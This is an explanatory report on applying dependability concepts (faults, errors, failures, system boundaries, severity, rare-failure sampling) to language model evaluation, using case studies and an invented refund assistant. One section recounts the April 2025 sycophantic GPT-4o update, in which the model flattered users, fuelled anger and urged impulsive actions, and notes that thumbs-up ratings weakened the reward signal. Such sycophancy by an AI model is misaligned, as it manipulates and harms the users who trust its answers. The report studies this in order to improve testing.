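# Latent faults and observed failures in language models: designing evaluations around the difference

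## Faults, errors and failures, and where they sit in a language model

Dependability engineering studies whether people can justifiably trust a computing system to do its job. The field developed around hardware and conventional software, and it distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which people tend to conflate in ordinary speech. A fault is a flaw, such as a wrong line in a program. An error is a wrong internal state that the flaw produces when the program runs. A failure happens when the people or machines relying on the system receive wrong service.

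Most evaluations of large language models record only failures. An evaluator supplies prompts, collects answers and counts the bad ones. A flaw that none of the prompts triggers is not counted, so the model passes and is deployed with the flaw.

### The chain from fault to failure

The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, which grew out of an effort that began in 1980. The paper defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, which make up its environment. The system boundary separates the two. The service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be a person or another system. The part of the system's state that users can perceive where they receive the service is external, and the rest is internal.

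A failure is the event in which a system passes from correct to incorrect service. Service is correct when it does what the system is for, which may differ from what the written specification says, because the specification may itself be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Naming the fault involves judgement because a wrong line of code has causes of its own, such as a vague brief or a rushed schedule, and someone has to decide where to stop tracing them, usually at something that somebody could repair.

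A fault is active while it is producing an error and dormant the rest of the time. Most internal faults alternate between the two states, and the input that activates a dormant fault is called its activation pattern. A dormant fault differs from a latent error, which is an error that is present but undetected. A fault is solid if engineers can reproduce its activation at will and elusive if they cannot. Avižienis and colleagues classify most of the faults left in large, complex software as elusive, because their activation depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

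Laprie's lecture slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, show faults, errors and failures as a chain with labelled arrows. Activation leads from a fault to an error, propagation from the error to a failure, and causation from that failure to a new fault elsewhere.

Microsoft's cloud service went through every step from fault to failure on 29 February 2012. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) describes how the guest agent, a small program inside each virtual machine, created a security certificate valid for one year. It calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year, which on leap day gave 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. The fault was the rule for adding a year, and the error was the impossible date. The activation pattern was the creation of a new certificate on leap day. This mostly happened when a virtual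 machine started up, so machines already running did not activate the fault. When the pattern occurred, certificate creation broke down and the guest agent failed by shutting itself off.

For the software around the guest agent, the same event was a fault. A second program on the physical server, the host agent, waited 25 minutes for contact and then restarted the virtual machine. After three attempts without contact, it classed the server's hardware as broken. The controller for the group of servers then moved the affected virtual machines to other servers, where the date calculation went wrong again. In groups that were in the middle of a software update, enough servers had dropped out after 75 minutes to trip a safety threshold, which stopped the automatic repairs.

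The same pattern occurs whenever one system contains another. Once an error reaches a component's interface, the component has failed, and whatever depends on it receives wrong service as an external fault. The larger system may still be serving its own users correctly at that point. An external fault can harm a system only through a weakness, which Avižienis and colleagues call a vulnerability. Here, the vulnerability was the host agent's inability to tell a software crash from a hardware defect.

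Many errors never cause a failure, and the 2004 taxonomy gives two reasons. The first is redundancy in the system's structure, such as a second calculation, a check or a spare copy, which stops the error. Designers usually add redundancy on purpose, but some is accidental, since it is hard to build a system with none. The second is the system's behaviour, since the wrong part of the state may never be needed, or something may overwrite it before it is used. Both have drawbacks for an evaluator. For example, redundancy that compensates for errors without signalling them can also hide its own gradual loss.

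### A fault that shows on one day in 1,461

An invented example, simpler than Microsoft's, makes the arithmetic visible. A routine works out dates for a larger program and is wrong only on 29 February, which is 1 day in 1,461 over a four-year cycle. Half of its errors reach the program's output. In the other half the program overwrites the date or never uses it. A failure from this fault needs an activation and then a propagation, so:

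failure rate = activation rate × propagation probability

The activation rate is the share of inputs that activate the fault. The propagation probability is the chance that the resulting error reaches the output. Their product is the failure rate, which here is 1/1,461 × 1/2, or an average of one failure in every 2,922 random dates.

A tester who tries 1,000 random dates will see no failure with probability (1 − 0.00034)^1,000, or about 71%. About 50% of such samples contain no 29 February. Another 21% contain one and trigger an error in the routine, but the test passes because the error never reaches the output. Choosing dates more carefully would ensure that the sample includes a leap day, but it would not reliably expose the errors that never reach the output. To catch those, the tester has to check the routine's intermediate result.

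Different factors can also give the same product. Another routine could produce an error on every date, with the program discarding all but one in 2,922 of them. Its failure rate would be identical, so we could not distinguish the two routines by counting failures. The routine that always errs is arguably more alarming, because a small change to the surrounding program could let all of its errors through.

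Then there is the word "random", which carries a good deal of the calculation. An operational profile is the probability distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. If the routine takes dates of birth from customers, random dates are a fair approximation. If it reads today's date, as Microsoft's guest agent did, it meets no 29 February for four years and then meets nothing else for a day. A thousand tests on an afternoon in March would have no chance of activating the fault. (How tight a bound a clean run of tests puts on the failure rate is a separate, statistical matter.)

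### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers run a very large body of text, the training data, through a network of arithmetic operations and adjust the network's numbers, typically billions of them, until it predicts the next piece of text well. These numbers are called weights. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and scored responses to make it follow instructions.

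In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes how a model then generates an answer. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model processes them layer by layer, and the numbers it computes along the way are its internal activations. Each pass ends in a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually by sampling among the more likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce different answers. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

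Users rarely use a model on its own. Developers add standing instructions (the system prompt) and tools that let the model look things up or take actions. Serving software passes requests and answers back and forth. When a model works through a task over many steps, people call the combination an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls everything in the agent except the model the harness.

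The running example is an invented assistant that answers customers of an online shop about refunds. It handles 200,000 conversations a month and consists of a language model, a system prompt, a tool that looks up orders, a tool that pays refunds, and serving software. Suppose the model learned from old policy documents in its training data that electronics can be returned within 30 days, but the shop now allows only 14.

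| Link in the chain | Where it can sit | In the illustrative refund assistant | Visible from prompts and answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant fault | Training data, weights, prompts, tools, serving code | The outdated 30-day rule | No |
| Activation | An input or condition | A customer wants to return headphones on day 20 | Only if some test prompt has this form |
| Error | Internal activations, text generated so far, stored notes, tool results | The model's working state treats the headphones as returnable | Usually not |
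| Propagation | Later layers, later tokens, calls to tools | The mistake carries over into a request to the refund tool | Only in a log of the intermediate steps |
| Failure | The answer or action at the system boundary | The assistant pays money the shop does not owe | Yes, if the grader knows the current policy |

The table assumes that learned weights can contain faults, which is open to dispute when nobody wrote a specification for them. The rest of the mapping is easier to defend. If the refund tool independently checks the purchase date and rejects the request, redundancy has stopped the payment. If the customer gives up before the model calls the tool, the wrong state is never used.

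Experiments show that an error inside a model can either spread or die out. Huang and colleagues flipped single bits inside three open models, of roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, on 13 tasks. A flip in the activations directly affects one pass through the network, and if the current token comes out unchanged, generation mostly continues as normal. A flipped weight stays wrong for every later pass. On a set of programming problems, the models averaged 42.4% correct without any flip, 40.2% when the flip hit activations while the model was reading the prompt, and 38.2% when it hit a weight at that stage. Later layers tended to damp disturbances that began in early or middle layers, but disturbances in the last three or four layers had no later layers to damp them. Because flipped bits imitate hardware damage, the experiment shows how a disturbance travels but is poor evidence about how flaws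 picked up in training behave.

The pattern is similar at the scale of whole tasks. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the 2004 definition of an error to mark 1,403 error events in the logs of agents that operated websites and office software. The agents recovered from 725 of them, about 52%, without outside help. In 172 of those cases, the log contains no point at which the agent identified the problem, and the agent got past it through ordinary work on the task. An agent that recovers from one error may still fail to finish the task. The underlying models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the share may well be different now.

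Sampling makes it harder to tell solid faults from elusive ones, because the same prompt may produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Almost any fault in a language model can look elusive to a tester who sends each prompt only once. Huang and colleagues made their runs repeatable by always taking the highest-scoring token. This method is good for diagnosis, but it does not reproduce the conditions of a product that samples its output. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for measuring knowledge or reasoning while giving little insight into stability or reproducibility.

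### What an evaluation normally observes

A standard evaluation observes only the prompt and the resulting answer or action, so a pass can have several explanations. The system may have no relevant fault, or it may have one that the prompt left dormant. The prompt may have activated a fault, but the resulting error never affected the output. Or the answer may have been wrong and the grader missed it. This last risk is part of what testers call the oracle problem, the problem of deciding whether an output is right.

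A failed test is also ambiguous. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), an international vocabulary standard, notes that the number of failures found in testing may differ from the number of faults present. Testing can miss faults, and one fault can cause failures that look unrelated.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that studies of agents also typically sort failures into categories without examining how faults arise in components and lead to symptoms. Wang and colleagues tried to trace failures back to their faults in 95 failed runs. The fault entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between its entry and the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. A language model annotated the runs one at a time, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

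We can accept another of their findings without such caution, because it comes from a plain text search. In 26 of 58 runs of one agent system, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the agent that coordinated the others, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who scored only the answers would have blamed the model for those failures.

Serving software can also fail without reporting an error. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that connects applications to model providers, describes the most dangerous ones as overwhelmingly silent, meaning that the request returns the normal success code but corrupted content. The catalogue is based on case studies and does not measure how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that a request succeeded because it returned no error.

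### Four activities and the links they reach

Engineers have more than one way of getting at the chain, and the 2004 taxonomy sorts them by what they do to the system.

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. It reveals a fault only when an input activates the fault, the resulting error reaches the output, and the check covers the part of the output that is wrong. The last condition is easy to neglect. During the leap-day repairs, Microsoft tried a corrected software package on a single server, where the virtual machines started and appeared healthy, but nobody tested their network connections. The package contained an incompatible networking component, and when engineers pushed it to seven groups of servers at once, every virtual machine in them lost its network connection, including those that had been working.

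Static inspection examines a system without running it. For ordinary software, that means reading or analysing the code, and a reviewer who noticed "add one to the year" could have found the leap-day fault in any month. Inspection is especially useful for dormant faults because it doesn't require the input that activates them. It can't give the failure rate on its own, because the rate also depends on how often users supply that input. Prompts, tool code and training data can all be inspected by reading them. Weights are harder to inspect because no single number among several billion looks wrong.

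Fault injection deliberately puts faults or errors into a system to see how far errors travel and whether the defences hold, without waiting for a fault to be activated in normal use. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents' tool calls. A tool's failure is an external fault to the agent, so the study placed a program between the two that could corrupt, delay or drop the tool's replies. Some of the faults recurred on every call, some occurred once and some came in bursts. The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The share of runs that reached an end fell far less, from between 95% and 100% to between 88% and 97%, so an evaluator who counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage. The study weighted the faults by how often each kind appears in public bug reports,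 so the weights reflect the mix of reported problems, not how often tools fail in service.

Failure forecasting, which Avižienis and colleagues call fault forecasting, estimates how often failures will occur and how bad they will be. Forecasters can measure the failure rate directly by testing on inputs that follow the operational profile, or they can estimate the activation rate and the propagation probability separately and multiply them. The accuracy of a direct measurement depends on how closely the test inputs match real use. Avižienis and colleagues call this match coverage, and they use the same word for the share of a stated class of faults that a technique handles.

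### Two vocabularies for the same words

ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 orders the terms differently from the 2004 scheme. Its first sense of "error" is a human action that produces an incorrect result, and its first sense of "fault" is the manifestation of an error in software. Under these definitions, a programmer's error leaves a fault in the program, and the fault can cause a failure. In the 2004 scheme, the fault comes first and the error is a state of the running system, so the programmer's mistake is a human-made fault. The standard also lists senses close to the 2004 ones further down, including "erroneous state of the system" as its third meaning of "error", so two people can cite the same entry and mean different things.

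The disagreement extends to AI. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) observes that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards and domains, and recommends the ISO/IEC/IEEE usage for AI systems. That usage is reasonable for risk assessment but less convenient for evaluating language models, because much of that work concerns wrong internal states that may or may not reach the output, and it helps to have a single word for those states.

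From here on, this report uses the terms in their 2004 order. A fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error, an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is an event at the system boundary. "Latent fault" means the same as "dormant fault", while a latent error is an undetected error. The activation of a fault is unrelated to a network's internal activations. The "error rate" in machine-learning papers is the share of wrong answers, so it measures failures.

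## Setting the system boundary and defining failure

Before counting failures, an evaluator has to decide which system they are testing and what counts as a failure. Either decision can change the measured failure rate severalfold, even when the model stays the same.

### One refund and three boundaries

Suppose the shop in the refund assistant example also has reviewers who must approve every refund before the shop pays it. A customer asks to return headphones on day 20. The system prompt states the 14-day limit, but the model applies the 30-day rule from its training data and requests a refund. The refund tool does not check dates, so it sends the request to the reviewers.

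If the boundary contains only the model, the service is the text the model returns, and the request is a failure because it contradicts the prompt. If the boundary also includes the prompts and tools, the request starts as an error inside the assistant. It becomes a failure only when it reaches the queue, where the reviewers receive the assistant's service. If the boundary includes the reviewers too, the assistant is one component of a larger product. Its failure acts as a fault in the product, and the resulting error is the wrong entry in the queue. The product fails only if a reviewer approves the entry and the shop pays.

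The choice of boundary can change the failure rate tenfold. Suppose that in 200,000 conversations, the model requests 1,000 refunds that it should not. The refund tool rejects 600 of them because the order number is wrong or the customer has already received the money. Of the 400 that reach the queue, the reviewers reject 300, and the shop pays 100. The failure rate is 0.5% for the model, 0.2% for the assistant and 0.05% for the product.

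A team choosing between two models needs the 0.5% figure, while a shop deciding whether to launch needs the 0.05% figure. But the lower figure holds only while the reviewers stay alert. If they start approving requests out of habit, the product's rate can rise towards 0.2% even though the model hasn't changed, so measuring at more than one boundary is worthwhile.

A test of the model alone also has to specify what information the model receives. If the system prompt had left out the 14-day limit, the 30-day answer might have been as good as any model could give, and the fault would be in the prompt.

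Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors mostly examine either a model in isolation or a finished application as a black box. Auditors who examine only the model miss how other components affect its behaviour, while those who examine the application may notice the combined effect but often can't tell which components produced it.

### Defining failure without a complete specification

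Nobody has a complete specification for a conversation about a refund, and a specification would not settle every case. If a system follows its written specification but still fails its purpose, the cause is what Avižienis and colleagues call a specification fault. The specification's writers may have omitted something or included something wrong, such as an unwarranted assumption. People may recognise the fault only from its consequences.

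In the illustrative shop, the policy allows returns within 14 days of purchase. A parcel arrives on day 16, the customer asks the next day to return it, and the assistant refuses. The assistant has followed the rule, but the shop never meant to sell goods that nobody could return. The shop should change the policy, since retraining the model would waste effort.

A workable definition of failure covers both required and forbidden behaviour, because an assistant that turned every customer away would satisfy a list of prohibitions alone. The refund assistant must look up the order before deciding, state the current policy correctly, and hand over to staff when the policy does not cover the case. It must not issue a refund without an order record or reveal another customer's details.

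The definition also has to rank failures. Avižienis and colleagues describe two ends of the scale. The harm from a minor failure costs about as much as correct service is worth, while the harm from a catastrophic one costs orders of magnitude more. The levels in between depend on the application, and each usually comes with a highest acceptable probability. For the refund product, with its reviewers, an invented scale might look like this:

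| Severity | Example | Highest acceptable rate | Allowance in 200,000 conversations | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The assistant asks twice for the order number | 1 in 200 | 1,000 | Automated grader |
| Serious | The shop pays or refuses a refund against its policy | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | Automated grader, with staff checking a sample |
| Catastrophic | A customer sees someone else's address and payment details | 1 in 2 million | 0.1 | Two members of staff |

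The product with 100 wrong payments a month would have five times as many serious failures as the limit allows. Avižienis and colleagues call this a dependability failure, meaning that the system fails more often or more severely than is acceptable.

They also separate failures that a system signals from those it does not. An assistant that admits it can't decide and passes the customer to a colleague does less damage than one that confidently gives the wrong answer. The definition of failure should state how to score each.

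### Behaviour documents as partial specifications

Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and an evaluator can borrow from them. Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as a partial specification, so a breach may mean that the system failed or that the policy describes the requirement badly. The same applies to a breach of a developer's document.

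OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to exercise good judgement where their instructions do not explicitly cover a situation. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The shop still has to specify how its model should handle the headphones on day 20.

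The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values often conflict. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases, where an evaluator most needs a ruling. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet the new text. Anyone who defines failure by this document should therefore expect to find failures, and will need severity levels to sort them.

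Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI turned an earlier edition of the Model Spec into a test. The team selected 225 clauses and prepared 596 short conversations, each with a rubric that briefly explains what compliance means in that case. In one conversation, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, anything other than one haiku is non-compliant. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if its median score is 6 or 7.

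Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by frequency in real use. The prompts cover simple, everyday situations, with fewer than three per clause. The older models probably scored lower partly because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained them, and such a change can make a model noncompliant even if the model stays the same.

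### How far the definition moves the failure rate

Repeated-prompt stress testing puts numbers on this. The method borrows from hardware engineering, where testers put a component under stress to bring out failures sooner. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent 90 prompts on safety and security to several models, 100 times each, with the randomness of sampling turned down to its minimum. A grader model then gave every answer one label. Broadwater counted failures in three ways for two small open models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B:

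| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.25 |
| Medium: also answers that do not explicitly refuse a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.37 |
| Broad: also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.49 |

Gemma fails more often than GPT-OSS under every definition, but the ratio of their failure rates varies from about 2.5 to more than 11. Gemma failed to refuse explicitly in 14.1% of its answers and produced no gibberish, while GPT-OSS failed to refuse explicitly in only 0.5% and produced gibberish in 6.1%. A developer whose software can detect gibberish and ask again might reasonably ignore the failure rate under the broad definition. Publishing the rate for each label lets readers add up the rates that matter to them.

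Most of Gemma's medium rate comes from one instruction to the grader. If a prompt has harmful intent, an answer passes only if it explicitly refuses. A harmless reply that steers the user elsewhere counts as a failure, although many people would call it good service. Broadwater checked 100 of the grader's verdicts by hand and recommends a further check on how it separates explicit refusals from harmless redirections.

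The paper's comparison between shallow and repeated testing needs more caution. Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 with three answers per prompt and half marks for a missing refusal, and Broadwater presents the later failures as risk that such shallow testing obscures. But applying the same marking to the label rates from 100 answers per prompt gives only about 0.88. Extra samples make an average steadier but do not systematically raise or lower it, and the gap is too large to be chance. A difference in grading therefore seems a more likely explanation than the number of samples.

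### Judges and disputed cases

Graders need testing as well. For each prompt, Guo and Wolfe's team wrote hypothetical answers, which people labelled as compliant or non-compliant, and compared those labels with the verdicts under the rubric. Where the two disagreed, the team looked for the mistake in the rubric, in the grader's reading of it and in the human label. An evaluator of the refund assistant should add the policy itself to that list, because of cases like the late parcel. (The software that runs the tests can be faulty too.)

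When an answer stays in dispute, two people can judge it separately, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote it. If they disagree, someone with authority over the policy, such as the shop's head of customer service, decides. The evaluator then adds the decision to the definition of failure and regrades earlier answers of the same kind.

Results should show the disputed cases separately until there is a ruling on them. If 2,000 graded conversations contain 30 clear failures and 20 disputed ones, the observed failure rate is between 1.5% and 2.5%, depending on the rulings. It also helps to settle as much of the definition of failure as possible before anyone sees the results, because evaluators may otherwise be tempted to decide that their favoured model's failures do not count.

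### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company tested the model before release. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but also included questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A trial with a small number of users recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The automated test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model.

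No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good results, released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The company's early diagnosis was that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Reward signals are the scores that training pushes a model to increase, and one of the changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to them.

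The omission was mainly in the last link of the chain, the recognition of a failure. The testers' unease suggests that the fault was already active before the release and was affecting the output. OpenAI had a written rule against this behaviour but no test based on it that could stop a release. The activation link may also have had a gap, since OpenAI admits that its automated tests were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour.

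The user trial was a poor substitute for the missing test because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI used thumbs ratings in both training and evaluating the model, so the same bias could affect both stages. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to block releases over behavioural problems even when the only evidence is qualitative.

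### Accidents in which no component failed

An older objection to explaining accidents as chains of failures is that changes can look good separately and do harm together. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson argues that some accidents come from "dysfunctional interactions between non-failed components". One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was operating exactly as specified when it mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, so it is meaningless to call a valve safe without knowing the plant around it.

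She also distrusts the search for a first cause, because investigators tend to stop at an event that is familiar, breaks a standard or has a known fix. After a friendly-fire attack on a helicopter over Iraq in 1994, the official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to change to the required radio frequency, but left out that their commander had exempted helicopters from this requirement.

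Neumann and Singh imagine a similar case with a language model. An employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier labels this a mental health crisis, and the language model writes a suitable response to a crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file over a moment of stress. The classifier may have been correct given what the database supplied, in which case it would be wrong to blame it.

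One can defend the chain by widening the system boundary to the whole lander. At that level, the requirements that let sensor noise count as touchdown contained a specification fault, the premature command was an error, and the crash was a failure. Avižienis and colleagues allow this, since in their scheme the chain can also run through interactions between components.

Leveson finds a version of this reply insufficient. Other researchers had added levels for management, companies, regulators and government above the chain of events, but she argues that keeping event chains at each level limits the benefit. In her own model, STAMP, the analyst starts from the constraints that keep a system safe and looks for the reasons they were not enforced. In the refund example, one constraint would be that the system pays no refund unless the purchase date is within the limit. The evaluator would then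 find that the tool does not check dates and that the reviewers may be assuming it does.

The reply also doesn't settle how far to widen the boundary. It could extend past the refund product to include the shop's payment company and the shop's customers, who may tell one another which phrases win refunds. The wider the boundary, the less likely it is that anyone has specified what correct service means inside it or can observe all of it. Neumann and Singh note that typically no single party sees every component. A wider boundary also doesn't help much in choosing what to test beforehand, since even ten components form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

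Harm that builds up slowly is also difficult to fit into the 2004 scheme, which defines a failure as an event and so requires it to happen at a particular moment. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Weeks of slightly too agreeable answers might harm someone even if each answer would pass on its own, and widening the system boundary would not show the evaluator when the service became incorrect.

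## Listing the faults a language model may contain

After defining failure, an evaluator can look for its possible causes. In ordinary software, the evaluator can suspect particular pieces of code, but a language model offers far fewer identifiable candidates. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* that developers of conventional systems write the decision logic into the source code, whereas a neural network derives its logic from data. Nobody specified what any individual weight should be, so it is unclear what would make a weight wrong. A bad behaviour may also depend on millions of weights at once, and the same weights may contribute to useful behaviour elsewhere. Saying that such a model "contains a fault" may therefore mean only that it sometimes fails.

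### Fault, insufficiency or behaviour alone

One reply is to keep the word "fault" as defined, since a hypothesised cause need not be small or have its own specification. Faults in ordinary programs can also lack an exact location. The refund tool in the illustrative shop does not check purchase dates because a line is missing, and a programmer could add it in several places. Yu and colleagues likewise use "fault" for the root cause of a failure in an AI system, and their candidates include flawed algorithms, poor model design and bad data. If the developers retrained the refund model without the old policy documents and the 30-day mistakes stopped, the documents would be the fault, whichever weights had changed. However, retraining is expensive, so the supposed cause often remains a guess.

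Car makers faced a related problem, because a driver-assistance system can cause a crash while every part of it works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), the first edition of the functional safety standard ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics but not how well the electronics perform in normal operation. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can lie in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of an electronic element. The software company itemis gives the example of a camera that fails to detect an obstacle in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, a later document on AI in road vehicles, also uses the concept of insufficiencies. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, so the wording may change.

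This vocabulary suits language models in that we can call a model's performance insufficient without finding a wrong weight. When the refund model absorbed the old policy documents, training worked as intended and nothing in the model broke, but its performance is insufficient for a shop with a 14-day limit. We do need a requirement to judge the performance against, such as the shop's limit of one serious failure in 10,000 conversations. The term is also little help with repairs, because it applies both to a model with one peculiar weakness and to a model that is mediocre throughout. It overlaps with the older vocabulary too, because Avižienis and colleagues already count a bad specification as a fault. The two vocabularies differ mainly over poor performance for which nobody can name a narrower cause.

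Evaluators can also leave out internal causes and measure only behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this in practice, though it does not argue that causes are meaningless. It measures whether a model consistently produces correct outputs, and it uses only single questions so that the results reflect the model and not the tools around it. This approach works on models whose weights are secret, and it does not depend on a correct theory of the model's internals. But a failure rate on one set of prompts does not explain why the model failed on them, so evaluators have little basis for predicting which other prompts it will fail on.

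Whether to list a specific fault depends partly on how the failures are distributed. A specific fault could explain why failures cluster around some feature of the input. If they are spread evenly, evaluators may only be able to say that the model is not good enough.

### Failures that gather around one number

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for structure in the rare failures of models on school mathematics. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct. They turned word problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in the blanks to produce about 100,000 versions of each of nine templates. In one template, somebody juggles a number of balls, a given fraction of them are golf balls, and a given fraction of the golf balls are blue. The model has to work out how many golf balls are blue.

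The study tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It gave each model several attempts at every problem and took a majority vote. A wrong winner or a tie counted as a failure. In the leading cases, one value in one blank accounted for most of the failures:

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of problems with it | Share of failures with it | Typical mistake |
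|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sugar and water in a given ratio | 1 cup of water | 7% | 86% | Converts cups into teaspoons, which the problem does not call for |
| gpt-oss | Blue golf balls | 2/7 | 3% | 82% | Works out 84 × 2/7 as 12 instead of 24 |
| Gemini | Fruit harvest | 35 units of land | 11% | 81% | Gets 35 × 43 wrong |

The template allows 31 fractions in the blank where 2/7 appears, so gpt-oss is about 137 times as likely to fail a problem with 2/7 as one with another fraction. But its overall failure rate on this template was at most 0.142%, so it failed fewer than 4% of the problems with 2/7. The fraction is therefore only part of the activation pattern, and the rest presumably depends on the other numbers. The pattern is clearer for Gemini. With 24 votes per problem, the study's measure of concentration reached its maximum for both the area of land and the yield, so practically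 every remaining failure involved the product 35 × 43.

Sampling all problems equally is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 10 million problems. Kim and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy method, which learns where to sample. It starts by choosing all values equally often, then after each round raises the probability of the values that appeared in failed problems. The study ran ten rounds and moved only a tenth of the way towards the new probabilities each time. It then mixed some equal sampling back in, so that every problem kept a chance of selection.

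A sample chosen in this way contains far too many failures, so the estimate has to correct for that:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ f(Z) × P(Z)/Q(Z)

Here N is the number of sampled problems, and f(Z) is 1 if problem Z fails and 0 if it does not. P(Z) is the problem's probability under equal sampling, and Q(Z) is its probability under the learned sampling. If the method picks a problem 20 times as often as equal sampling would, a failure on that problem counts as one twentieth. (Other estimators for rare failures use different shortcuts.)

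With 16 votes on the fruit problem, the method needed 156 times fewer samples than equal sampling to reach an equally narrow confidence interval for Gemini. That was by far the largest gain. Most others were more than twofold, but with only 4 votes the gain on the same problem was 1.06-fold. The method also separated models that look alike on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, where both models were more than 99.9% accurate, it estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss and 0.061% for Qwen.

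However, failures did not always cluster around particular values. Gemini failed on 2.59% of the versions of a problem about popcorn, but no single value dominated those failures, and learned sampling brought no improvement. Nine pairings of model and template produced too few failures to study. School mathematics also makes the search unusually easy, because the blanks in the templates provide a ready-made list of features, which nobody has for refund conversations.

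These results describe only inputs and answers, so someone who measures behaviour alone can accept them all. The fault hypothesis also predicts that a single repair should fix the whole group of failures. Kim and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on the problematic inputs or adding safeguards for them, but tried neither. Their study is good evidence for activation patterns but weaker evidence that each pattern has one cause.

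### Repeatable failures and sampling noise

The majority vote removes occasional slips from these results and leaves the failures that a particular input causes more often than not. Suppose a model gets one problem wrong in 10% of its answers and another in 60%, always with the same wrong answer. With 16 votes, and ties counting as failures, the vote fails on the easier problem about once in 16,000 tries and on the harder one 86% of the time. This helps with diagnosis, but it would overstate the reliability of the refund assistant, which answers each customer only once.

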